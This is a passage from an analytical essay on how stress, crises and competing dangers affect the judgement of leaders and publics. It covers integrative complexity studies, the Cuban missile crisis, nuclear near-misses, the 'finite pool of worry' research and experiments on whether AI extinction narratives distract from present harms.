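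A high score for complexity does not mean good judgement, because complex thinking takes time and energy and can delay a response to an opponent who has no interest in compromise. At the Munich conference in 1938, Hitler, whose reasoning was simple, outmanoeuvred the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain, whose reasoning was fairly complex. Suedfeld and his colleagues also reject the assumption that every declaration of war is a failure of decision-making.

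### Crises with and without war

Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) made the first important comparison in *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*. They scored the complexity of government messages from two crises that ended in war, those of 1914 and of 1950 in Korea, and from three that ended peacefully: the 1911 confrontation between France and Germany over Morocco, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The messages were significantly less complex in the crises that led to war. Complexity fell as the 1914 crisis approached its climax, but rose as the Cuban missile crisis approached its own.

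Five crises are a small sample, however many messages each produced. Even if both wars had ranked below all three peaceful crises in complexity, chance alone would produce that order one time in ten. Later studies found that Israeli and Arab speeches at the United Nations became markedly simpler in the few months before major wars in the Middle East. But they also found that American and Soviet leaders' reasoning became less complex before the two main crises over Berlin, then more complex during them, and neither crisis led to war. A fall in complexity may therefore signal a coming confrontation rather than war specifically.

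*Changes in Integrative Complexity Prior to Surprise Attacks* (Suedfeld and Bluck, 1988) examined nine twentieth-century crises that ended in a surprise attack. The attackers' integrative complexity fell from three months before the attack to two to four weeks before it. The target governments' complexity rose in the last few weeks, then dropped to about the attackers' level on the day of the attack.

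All nine cases ended in an attack, so they cannot show how often a government's language becomes simpler without an attack following. Suppose, hypothetically, that language becomes simpler before 80% of attacks and in 20% of confrontations that don't lead to one, and that 5% of confrontations lead to an attack. Out of 1,000 confrontations, language would become simpler in 40 that led to an attack and 190 that did not. An intelligence service that treated every such change as a warning would be wrong about five times in six.

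Suedfeld, his students or both carried out most of the first studies, as he acknowledges in his review *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010). A doctoral student at his university conducted the largest test so far, so it is not fully independent, but it uses far more data than the earlier studies and starts from two opposed predictions.

Morrison (2024), in *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, gave reasons why complex thinking by leaders could make violence either less or more likely. Leaders who think in a complex way may be better at finding arrangements that both sides can accept, which would prevent violence. But seeing a rival's point of view may also make them more likely to back down in a confrontation. Leaders who think simply may seem more determined, so rivals may be less willing to challenge them, which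 would also prevent violence.

For his 2023 presentation, *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison had a computer score 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders. He had enough text for 142 of the 175 crises since 1918 that involved at least one of the three countries. Leaders' complexity scores tended to be low in the two months before a crisis began. If he used the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, a leader who scored a quarter of a point higher had roughly 25% lower odds of entering a crisis.

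During the crises themselves, leaders scored 0.07 points lower if violence had set off the crisis, but 0.11 points higher if the crisis threatened their country's existence or grave damage to it. The second effect is small, less than a tenth of the range of average scores in the crises (1.29 to 2.58). It still matters here because it goes in the opposite direction from the threat-rigidity hypothesis, and a nuclear crisis poses this kind of threat.

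Leaders who scored lower responded more forcefully, on a scale from doing nothing to using violence. But this relation was no longer statistically significant once Morrison controlled for whether the crisis had begun with violence and how serious the threat was. A government that has just been attacked is likely both to speak more simply and to fight back, without either causing the other.

The finished dissertation added a second collection of confrontations and controlled for several variables. Lower complexity was associated with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, which favours the first prediction. Morrison found no significant relation between complexity and either who started the violence or how successful each side was.

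Individual crises often broke the pattern. The lowest average was that of American leaders in the Gulf of Tonkin crisis of 1964, after which the United States became much more deeply involved in the Vietnam War. But American leaders also scored very low in two crises of 1958, over Berlin and the Taiwan Strait, that ended without war. British leaders scored among the highest when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and again during the Munich crisis. They avoided war both times, but had to fight one in 1939.

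Another reason for caution is that a computer did the scoring. Suedfeld reported in 2010 that several attempts to automate the method had failed. He also tested a different program, which counts words such as "possibly" and "certainly", on speeches by Georgia's president before and during the 2008 war with Russia. The human scores closely followed the rise and fall in tension, but the program's scores did not. Morrison used another program, so this failure does not apply directly to Morrison's scores. Random scoring errors would usually hide a real relation rather than create a false one, but errors that were more common in speeches about fighting could do either.

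### Cause, decision or pose

Simple thinking might cause wars because a leader who sees only one legitimate view is less likely to find a compromise. It might also result from a decision to go to war, since a government that has made up its mind no longer needs to weigh alternatives. Or a leader might think in more complex terms but speak simply to sound firm.

The surprise attacks are evidence that leaders' simpler language is not all a pose. A government secretly preparing to attack has good reason to seem open-minded, but the attackers' language became simpler. Saddam Hussein's did too as a United Nations deadline approached, although Suedfeld and colleagues concede that a desperate leader might hope to frighten opponents with a stubborn tone. Students, who had no opponent to influence, also wrote more simply when researchers exposed them to noise.

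A more direct test is to compare what leaders say in public with what they say in private. If they simplify only for effect, their private words should stay complex. Two studies found this pattern and three did not. Even private papers are an imperfect check, because a president may write his diary with future historians in mind. Some leaders probably do simplify for effect at times, but that does not explain all the results.

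The strain of a crisis is harder to separate from the effect of having already made a decision. The Confederate general Robert E. Lee's complexity score averaged 4.60 at the battle of Antietam in 1862 but only 1.50 at Spotsylvania in 1864, as his army ran out of men and supplies. When he decided to surrender in 1865, his score immediately rose to a new high. If reaching a decision always simplified a person's thinking, his score should have stayed low, so strain seems to explain his earlier decline. In the surprise attacks, the intended victims were in at least as much danger as the attackers, but they still had to work out what was happening, and their complexity rose. Strain alone does not explain why they differed from the attackers, but the attackers' having already decided does.

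Suedfeld's own theory, the *cognitive manager model*, allows for both a rise and a fall in complexity. As people realise that a problem is important and difficult, they put more effort into it and their reasoning becomes more complex. This could explain why a threat to a country's existence goes with slightly higher scores. If the problem continues for too long, they run out of time and energy, their reasoning becomes simpler and they look for a simple way out, which in a crisis may be an attack. Because the model can explain either result, it can be properly tested only if researchers can say beforehand when leaders will run out of energy.

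The scores suggest that leaders' language changes as war becomes likely, but none of this evidence shows that simple thinking causes war. An intelligence service could use the change in language as a warning sign, though false alarms would be common. Anyone hoping to prevent wars by getting leaders to think in more complex ways would need evidence that this makes war less likely, and nobody can run an experiment to test this.

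### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He gathered a group of senior officials, later called the Executive Committee or ExComm, who kept the discovery secret for six days. At first Kennedy and most of the others leaned towards an air strike. They also considered an invasion, a naval blockade and a private approach to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The advisers split into groups, which wrote rival plans and criticised each other's. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would speak more freely.

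Kennedy chose the blockade, which put pressure on Khrushchev but left him time to respond. If news of the Soviet missiles in Cuba had leaked on the first day, Kennedy might have felt obliged to act at once, and the leading option then was bombing. The quality of the discussion therefore depended partly on the luck that the news stayed secret.

The planning for the Bay of Pigs had gone very differently. In April 1961 Kennedy let the CIA land about 1,400 Cuban exiles on the island's southern coast to try to overthrow Fidel Castro. The officials who designed the plan were also the main judges of whether it would work. Secrecy kept many of the government's Cuba specialists out of the planning, and some advisers who had doubts said little. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days.

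Better procedure may not fully explain why the missile crisis ended better than the Bay of Pigs, even though the president and several of his advisers were the same in both. Janis credited the procedure and treated the missile crisis as a model of how to avoid groupthink. But by 1962 Kennedy also had eighteen months' more experience and good reason to distrust confident predictions from the CIA and the armed forces. The Bay of Pigs plan might have failed however well his advisers had discussed it, and a careful discussion could still have led to a war over Cuba.

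A 1979 study by Tetlock provides some independent evidence about the two episodes. Tetlock scored leaders' public statements for integrative complexity, which is the degree to which a speaker recognises different perspectives and connects them. Statements by the president and secretary of state scored significantly higher in crises that Janis had not classed as groupthink than in those he had. However, public statements may not reflect how leaders reasoned in private, and researchers have since reclassified some of the crises.

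Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, also used private records. They found that American leaders' reasoning stayed moderately complex even at the most dangerous moments. Its complexity rose as they grasped the problem and compared solutions, then fell as the days passed without an answer, much as the cognitive manager model predicts. The reasoning of the advisers known as hawks was no less complex than that of the doves, so judging advisers only by how open-minded they sound might not reveal which of them favor bombing.

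The leaders' private remarks were also significantly more complex than their public ones. Kennedy told the country on television that the 1930s had shown where unchecked aggression leads. On this argument, firmness would both avoid war and protect American credibility, so there was no trade-off between them. In private, he considered removing American missiles from Turkey if the Soviets removed theirs from Cuba. An analyst in Moscow who scored only his speech for complexity would have underestimated his willingness to compromise.

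The scores of President Kennedy and his brother Robert did not fall late in the crisis as the others' did. Suedfeld and colleagues connect this with the brothers' knowledge of the secret offer to withdraw the missiles from Turkey later, and write that only the two of them knew about it. But the president's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later described a small meeting at which several other advisers heard of the offer and agreed to keep it secret. The brothers may have had more hope of a settlement than most of the group, but this cannot fully explain why their scores did not fall.

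### George on stress at the top

In *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, the political scientist Alexander George (1986) collected evidence on how stress affects leaders. He describes an inverted U, in which moderate stress makes people more alert and often improves their performance, while severe or prolonged stress makes it worse. The turning point varies between people and tasks, so the curve is little help in predicting how a particular president will cope. George also warns against relying too much on experiments with students, who are younger and less experienced than political leaders and often work alone.

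A high official in the Kennedy administration told George in 1984 that two important members of the ExComm had been unable to bear the stress, became passive and could not do their jobs. The others noticed and took over the two men's duties. George gives no names, and the story rests on one person's memory after 22 years, but Robert Kennedy and the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen also wrote that the pressure overwhelmed some able people. George accepts the general view that the group as a whole performed very well.

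Other leaders have broken down more publicly. Stalin seems to have fallen into a temporary depression after Germany invaded in 1941, and the British prime minister Anthony Eden came close to collapse after his attack on Egypt failed in 1956. Colleagues can often notice such a breakdown and respond, if the leader's position allows it. George was at least as worried about less visible effects, such as a tired official seizing on a familiar plan, overlooking its side effects or no longer asking for information.

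According to research on the outbreak of the First World War, as stress rose in 1914, European leaders sent far more messages, dismissed information that did not fit their expectations and thought mainly about immediate consequences. They also believed that their own options were running out while their opponents remained free to choose. If both sides believe this, each will wait for the other to prevent the war.

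George cites detailed case studies in which the quality of leaders' decisions often improved or stayed acceptable during crises, and he does not conclude that crises usually make leaders incompetent. It is hard to tell how far this contradicts the evidence from 1914, because historians have no direct measure of how much stress a leader felt. They may infer moderate stress from a good decision and acute stress from a bad one, in which case the inverted U relating stress to performance would fit every case.

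George favoured *multiple advocacy*, in which officials who really hold different views argue for them in front of the leader, with comparable access to information and staff. He was less hopeful about the devil's advocate, an adviser whose role is to object. Colleagues can listen politely to such a person and then carry on as before. When British ministers moved from groupthink towards multiple advocacy in their policy on Nazi Germany, their integrative complexity rose. This suggests that the procedure can change how a group reasons, but not that the group will choose a better policy.

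### What Washington did not know

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials reasoned without knowing that the Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. They also greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops, which was more than 40,000. Moscow had ordered its commanders not to use the nuclear weapons without permission, but apparently had no physical means of stopping them. An invasion, which several of Kennedy's military advisers wanted, could therefore have started a nuclear war in a way that American officials had not properly considered.

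On 27 October, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, its exhausted captain thought war had begun and wanted to prepare the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The accounts differ on how close he came to firing. The same day, Soviet forces shot down an American plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace.

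Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy to bomb the missile sites, later attributed the result to "plain dumb luck". This seems only partly right, because Kennedy's judgement reduced how much the two countries had to rely on luck. Officials in Washington could not have controlled what the submarine's officers did, but Kennedy's choice of a blockade rather than an invasion kept American soldiers away from weapons that nobody in Washington knew were there. Even without knowing about the weapons, he could see that a slower option left more room to recover from mistakes.

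### Near-misses as evidence

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, though he later said that he had been far from certain. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the warnings.

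A false alarm like the one Petrov faced can be evidence that the system is fragile, because a faulty satellite left the decision to one man's guess, or that it is robust, because the guess was sensible and several safeguards remained. If Petrov had reported an attack, his superiors could still have noticed that ground radar had found nothing, and the Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether to retaliate. Nobody knows what they would have done. Relations were very poor that month because Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner.

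The Lancet Commission counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams. An accident, such as the crash of a bomber carrying hydrogen bombs, could kill many people without starting a war, so the close calls are the better guide to the risk of war. They happened about once every three years. If each had carried the same chance of nuclear war, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all 21 would have been

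(1 − chance of war per close call)²¹

| Chance of war per close call | Chance of getting through all 21 | Risk of war per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2 million | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 3.3% |
| 3% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.3% | 94% | 0.1% |

The record is therefore strong evidence that a typical close call had much less than a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war. It is also fairly good evidence against a 10% chance, but we cannot use it to distinguish 3% from 0.3%. The yearly risk is still uncertain by a factor of ten, the same as if we had only counted the years without a nuclear war.

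Finding more incidents would not settle how dangerous these crises were. Governments keep some incidents secret, so there may have been more close calls than we know of. If historians found another 21, the world would seem to have been in danger more often, but each incident would seem less likely to end in war, because those did not lead to war either. Researchers on both sides could therefore cite the discovery. Futter and colleagues, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treat well-documented near misses as a reason for concern, while a more optimistic reader could treat them as a long series of successful tests.

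It would be more useful to know how many safeguards were left each time, and whether a crisis would weaken all of them together. Suppose three safeguards stand between a false alarm and a launch, and each independently fails one time in ten. All three then fail once in 1,000 alarms. If a crisis makes everyone expect an attack, so that each safeguard fails half the time, all three fail once in eight alarms, which makes a launch 125 times as likely. The fact that people handled an alarm easily in a quiet year is therefore poor evidence that they would handle it during something like the Cuban missile crisis.

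Technology can also weaken safeguards. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear War* (2023), an editorial by medical journals, gives the example of hypersonic missiles, which leave less time to tell an attack from a false alarm. Petrov had only minutes to make that judgment, and Kennedy needed six days to move from favoring an air strike to choosing a blockade.

People can also learn from a near-miss. In 1963 Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link because messages had travelled so slowly during the Cuban crisis. George thought the two governments had gradually learned rules of prudence, but he believed they had avoided war mostly because they both feared it. He also noted that they had been better at ending dangerous crises than at staying out of them. To remain useful, their experience had to be passed on to each new group of leaders, who would need to manage their first crisis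 well.

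## Do several dangers at once crowd each other out of attention?

In October 1962, Kennedy and his advisers could spend most of thirteen days on a single danger. A government today has to think about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI at the same time, along with its ordinary business. If people can pay attention to only so much, each new danger may draw attention away from older ones, and a society that starts to take AI seriously may stop thinking about nuclear weapons.

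Worry, attention and government resources could each run short without the others doing so. Attention is how much people think, read and talk about a danger, and government resources are the time officials give it and the money they spend on it. Someone can worry about nuclear war without having read about it for years, and officials can keep inspecting laboratories long after newspapers have cut their coverage of disease. Attention and officials' time must be limited because a day has only 24 hours, but it is much less obvious that worry is limited.

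### The finite pool of worry

The *finite pool of worry* is the hypothesis that when people worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber applied it to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), where she sought to explain why global warming alarmed the public less than it alarmed climate scientists. She argued that people protect themselves mainly when they feel worried, and that statistics rarely worry them as much as experience does. She warned that if campaigners made people more worried about the climate, those people might worry less about something else.

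Suppose a woman has at most ten units of worry and devotes six to nuclear war and four to pandemics. If she starts to devote three to AI, she has only seven left for the other two, although neither has become less dangerous. If she had been using only five units before, the hypothesis would not predict this drop. A fair test therefore needs a new danger that worries most people enough to bring them to their limit.

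Weber's main evidence came from an experiment with Argentine farmers. They faced the same crop decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather, and rated their worry about several risks from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate (a correlation of about −0.5), although one might expect anxious people to worry more about everything.

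The sample was small, though, as the significance levels Weber reports for the farmers' practices suggest fewer than 30 farmers. The farmers also rated the risks side by side, so they may have scored each risk relative to the others. A farmer who lowered his score for politics might have been as worried about the government as before and meant only that the weather now mattered more.

As an illustration, Weber also mentions that Americans seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the attacks of 11 September 2001. This fits the hypothesis, but a change in what people saw on the news could also explain it.

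### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

COVID-19 was a much larger test. Within a few months, people in most countries had a frightening new danger to think about, and researchers had already asked some of them about climate change.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth question asked about the threat to "you and your family", and the average answer fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

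In June 2020, the pandemic had clearly not made these respondents forget climate change. They were about evenly divided on whether COVID-19 or climate change was the bigger threat to Britain's future (43% to 42%). For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

People in Britain probably talked about climate change less during the pandemic, however. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% in its first six months. Any new topic lowers the share of all the others, but about 1.5% of tweets contained "covid", which would have lowered the climate share only to about 0.143%. Most of the fall must therefore have come from people changing what they chose to write about.

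The survey has two weaknesses. It measured what people believed about climate change rather than how anxious they felt, and Evensen and colleagues recommend more emotional measures for future work. There was also a lot of climate news between the two surveys, including school strikes and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while COVID-19 lowered it, leaving the average unchanged. However, people who had heard about these events did not change their views of climate change any more than people who had not.

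Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but were no less worried about it. The researchers concluded that attention to threats may be limited, but found little evidence that worry is. Their study is some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry hypothesis, which one of them, the psychologist Weber, had done much to spread.

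*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier presentation of the project, lists about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about COVID-19 increased also tended to become more worried about climate change. Worry may therefore spread from one danger to another, perhaps because frightened people find everything more threatening, or because people learned from the pandemic that disasters do happen.

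The effects in the survey were tiny, though. The regression tables for *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* show that, for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases, worry about the climate rose by 0.01, thoughts about it fell by 0.01, and worry about the economy rose by 0.06. The pandemic greatly affected what people wrote online and what newspapers printed, but it hardly changed people's survey answers about the climate.

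Other studies have found mixed results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research in which concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. During the pandemic, it fell slightly in Norway but rose in several other European countries. Evensen and colleagues suggest that these results differ because climate change had become a permanent worry for many people by 2020. If they are right, a new danger is easier to displace than an old one, and concern about AI would be more fragile than concern about nuclear war. But differences between a recession and a pandemic could also explain the results. In a recession, someone who fears for her job may decide that climate change is exaggerated because she doesn't want to pay for climate policy, rather than because she can only worry about so much.

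Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023, during the Russian invasion. More than half said that the war had changed their lives completely, yet 49% were rather or very worried that they would personally suffer from extreme weather within three years. People can evidently keep worrying about a slow danger while facing an immediate one, but without a survey from before the war, we can't tell whether they worried about it less than before.

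People might also worry less about a danger if it stays out of the news for long enough. Eco-Business' *The perceived seriousness of climate change is declining amid competing priorities* reports a survey of 33 countries by the consultancy GlobeScan, in which people saw climate change as less serious than they had a year earlier. The article attributes this to politicians, businesses and the media saying less about it. That is plausible, but politicians may also have said less because voters had stopped caring. The COVID-19 studies covered months, so they cannot show whether people would still worry about a danger after ten years of hearing little about it.

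### Does talk of extinction distract people from AI's present harms?

Concerns about AI might also compete with each other. Some critics say warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

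Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about its present harms, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing quality similar across topics. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, participants also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

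People who read about extinction rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about present harms, and in the first experiment they also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms. All the groups thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction, but it was probably a false alarm. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. However, Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the effects were real and each test had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, they could expect three or four false alarms. After a correction for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance. It also failed to appear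 in the third experiment, which was larger and had each participant rate all the harms instead of one.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses a few minutes later. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage. By 2024, everyone in the control group could already have read many stories about AI, so the experiments measured the effect of five more. The effect of a few headlines might fade by the next day, or a small effect might build up over hundreds of them.

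People at home can also ignore a message that they would read in a survey. Poliscidata's *Why Climate Messages Fail* summarises research by Nicholas Carnes and Geoffrey Henderson, who had a campaign group mail messages about climate change to people's homes. They argue that messages that work in survey experiments often fail in real campaigns because people never look at them. Similarly, each real headline about AI may affect readers less than one in an experiment.

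Many critics worry about editors, funders and regulators rather than individual readers. If a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in a year and 40 are about extinction, only 60 are left for everything else, however concerned its readers remain. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulation.

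*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one version of the critics' argument, in which talk of existential risk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, and this distracts people from present harms. The critics have not supplied the evidence that each step needs. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 could explain both the investment and the talk of extinction, in which case neither caused the other. More investment might also draw attention to present harms, since more people would be using the systems that cause them.

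### Why large numbers may not feel large

People can also attend to a danger without grasping how large it is. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who interviewed survivors of Hiroshima, used the term *psychic numbing* for a loss of feeling in response to mass death. Psychologists now often use it for a milder effect, in which concern grows more slowly than the number of victims.

Suppose that people's concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would then be 100 times as deadly as one that killed 100, but would cause only 10 times as much concern. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Eight billion deaths would be 80 million times as many as 100, but would cause less than 9,000 times as much concern.

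Studies of numbing give stronger evidence that people respond poorly to scale than that one identifiable victim moves them more than a million deaths. In a 1997 experiment by David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues, people valued aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000, as though they were responding to the proportion saved. In a related experiment, people gave about twice as much money to help one named child as to help millions of people described in statistics. When other psychologists repeated that second experiment in 2023 with about a thousand people, they found no such difference.

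In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Others first answered the same question about a danger that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and their median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

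The comparison with a city made people take extinction more seriously, but not nearly in proportion to the number of deaths. Eight billion deaths are 8,000 times as many as a million, so a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction has the same expected death toll as the certain loss of the city. People who demanded a chance of nearly 1 in 10 were not reasoning this way. They may have had trouble with such small probabilities, or they may have rejected multiplying deaths by probabilities, as some philosophers do.

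### Extinction against near-extinction

A death toll also leaves out what separates an existential catastrophe from a global one. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether ordinary people recognise the difference. They used a slightly changed version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked these from best to worst in that order. Schubert and colleagues then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80%, or between 80% and 100%.

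If only the number of deaths matters, going from no deaths to 80% of people dying is four times as bad as going from 80% to everyone. But humanity could recover after losing 80% of its people, while extinction would also prevent all future lives. Parfit thought this made the second step much worse than the first. Most participants disagreed unless the question changed what they were thinking about.

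| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors would have a long and far better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

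The table gives the share of people who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. Adding a few sentences about the long-term consequences doubled that share in both general samples. So people who didn't read those sentences seem to have been thinking mainly about the victims and hardly at all about the lost future.

People's answers seem to depend more on what they have in mind at the time than on numbness towards large numbers. If numbness were the whole cause, a short reminder about the future should have made little difference. However, participants may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

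It is also not a mistake to think that the first 80% of deaths is the greater loss. On some moral views, people who never exist lose nothing, so someone who holds such a view can consistently disagree with Parfit. The experiments are stronger evidence that people rarely think about the long-term future unprompted than that they judge it wrongly when they do.

### Priorities and public money

People's priorities also depend on whether they see the alternatives. In a survey of 185 Americans, Coleman and colleagues found that 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In a separate survey, 251 Americans ranked this goal among eight issues. It came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

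Everyday problems, rather than other catastrophes, therefore crowded out extinction. This was not because people thought extinction almost impossible, since the median American put its chance this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Both figures are well above the superforecasters' 1% in the Persuasion Tournament, although many people answer questions about small probabilities carelessly.

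Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general, so their results cannot show whether people who worry more about AI worry less about nuclear war or pandemics. To find out, researchers would need to question the same people about all three dangers several times, ideally before and after an event that made one danger much more prominent. Separate polls on each danger would not be enough, because someone can call all three "very serious" without having to choose between them.

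Support for spending is ambiguous in the same way. *Credible Threat*, a study of opinion about the coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw either as a greater threat were more likely to want the government to fund research on it. But people can favour more money for everything if nobody asks where it will come from. When Coleman and colleagues asked what share of the world's income should go to preventing extinction, the median answer was 11%, against the 2% that people thought it received, and the difference would have to be taken from other uses.

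Experiments on competing crises have produced mixed results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe one in which Europeans supported climate policies less after reading about COVID-19 or Russian aggression alongside climate change. In another, the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. Neither experiment measured what governments did. A health ministry and an arms-control office can work at the same time, so competition for official time is probably worst among the few ministers who have to decide about everything.

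People who worry about a risk often take one step to reduce it and then stop, even if several steps would protect them better. Weber calls this the *single action bias*. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an X-ray, for example, often stop looking and miss others. If the same happened in politics, officials might respond to alarm about AI by setting up an institute and feel that they had dealt with the problem.

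Weber's evidence from farming is less persuasive. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate or buy crop insurance, which she interprets as a sign of the bias. But farmers with stored grain have less to lose from a drought, so they have good reason to buy less insurance.

### Turning away from the news

People may also respond to too many dangers by avoiding news about all of them. The Reuters Institute, which surveys news audiences around the world, found in 2025 that 40% of people sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. They may have been avoiding wars and disasters, politics, or the amount of news, so this figure doesn't measure how people respond to existential risk. But together with the COVID-19 studies, it raises the possibility that some people will stay frightened of a danger while paying less attention to it and knowing less and less about it.

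Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction from AI have failed to produce lasting public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They write that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for groups that want to mobilise the public, which gives them a reason to find out what works but also a stake in the result.

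Their conclusion fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider present harms more likely. It does not prove that people avoid the subject of extinction out of fear, since they could also ignore it because they find it unconvincing. A campaign would need a different message in each case, because frightened people might respond to something practical they could do, while sceptical people would want better evidence.

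Fatalism, the belief that nobody can do anything about a danger, appears to be rare. In one of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 92% of Americans thought that humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In another, people rated how much various groups could do, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 5.8 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Someone who thinks that governments can do much more than ordinary citizens may still see little point in following the subject closely.

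### Do several dangers make people reason worse?

Berlinski and the Bulletin's board describe a decline in reasoning, which is different from a shift of attention. Someone who stops reading about nuclear war because they are reading about AI may still reason well about AI, and about nuclear war when they return to it.

Worry could still damage reasoning by taking up working memory, which stress also impairs. *Specific Pandemic-Related Worries Predict Higher Attention-Related Errors and Negative Affect*, a study of students in Britain, found that those with more worries about the pandemic also made more mistakes linked to poor attention. The link held after adjusting for how anxious the students generally were. But the worries may not have caused the mistakes, because students who find it hard to concentrate may also find it harder to put a worry out of their minds.

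The students' worries also all concerned one pandemic. To test the effect of several dangers, researchers could randomly assign people to think about one danger or three, then give everyone the same problems to solve. They would also have to measure how worried each person felt. Otherwise, if the people thinking about three dangers did worse, it could be because they were more frightened rather than because they had more to think about. The studies of COVID-19 and of AI headlines measured worry, attention and opinions about risk, but not how well people reasoned, so they provide no evidence that having several dangers in mind makes judgement worse.

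## Is society's ability to establish facts getting worse?

Calm, attentive people can still reach a wrong conclusion if they start from false information. Berlinski and the Bulletin's board both fear that new technology could mislead whole societies this way. If they are right, a country could misjudge the risk of nuclear war, pandemics or AI even without the stress or distraction that psychologists have studied.

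### Epistemic security

Researchers call protection against this kind of failure *epistemic security*. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a society's ability to avert threats to the ways it produces, distributes, acquires and assesses reliable information. When a new disease appears, for example, a laboratory has to identify it, and officials or journalists have to report the result. People then have to see the report among everything else they read and recognise that it is more reliable than a rumour. A failure at any of these steps is enough to leave them misinformed.

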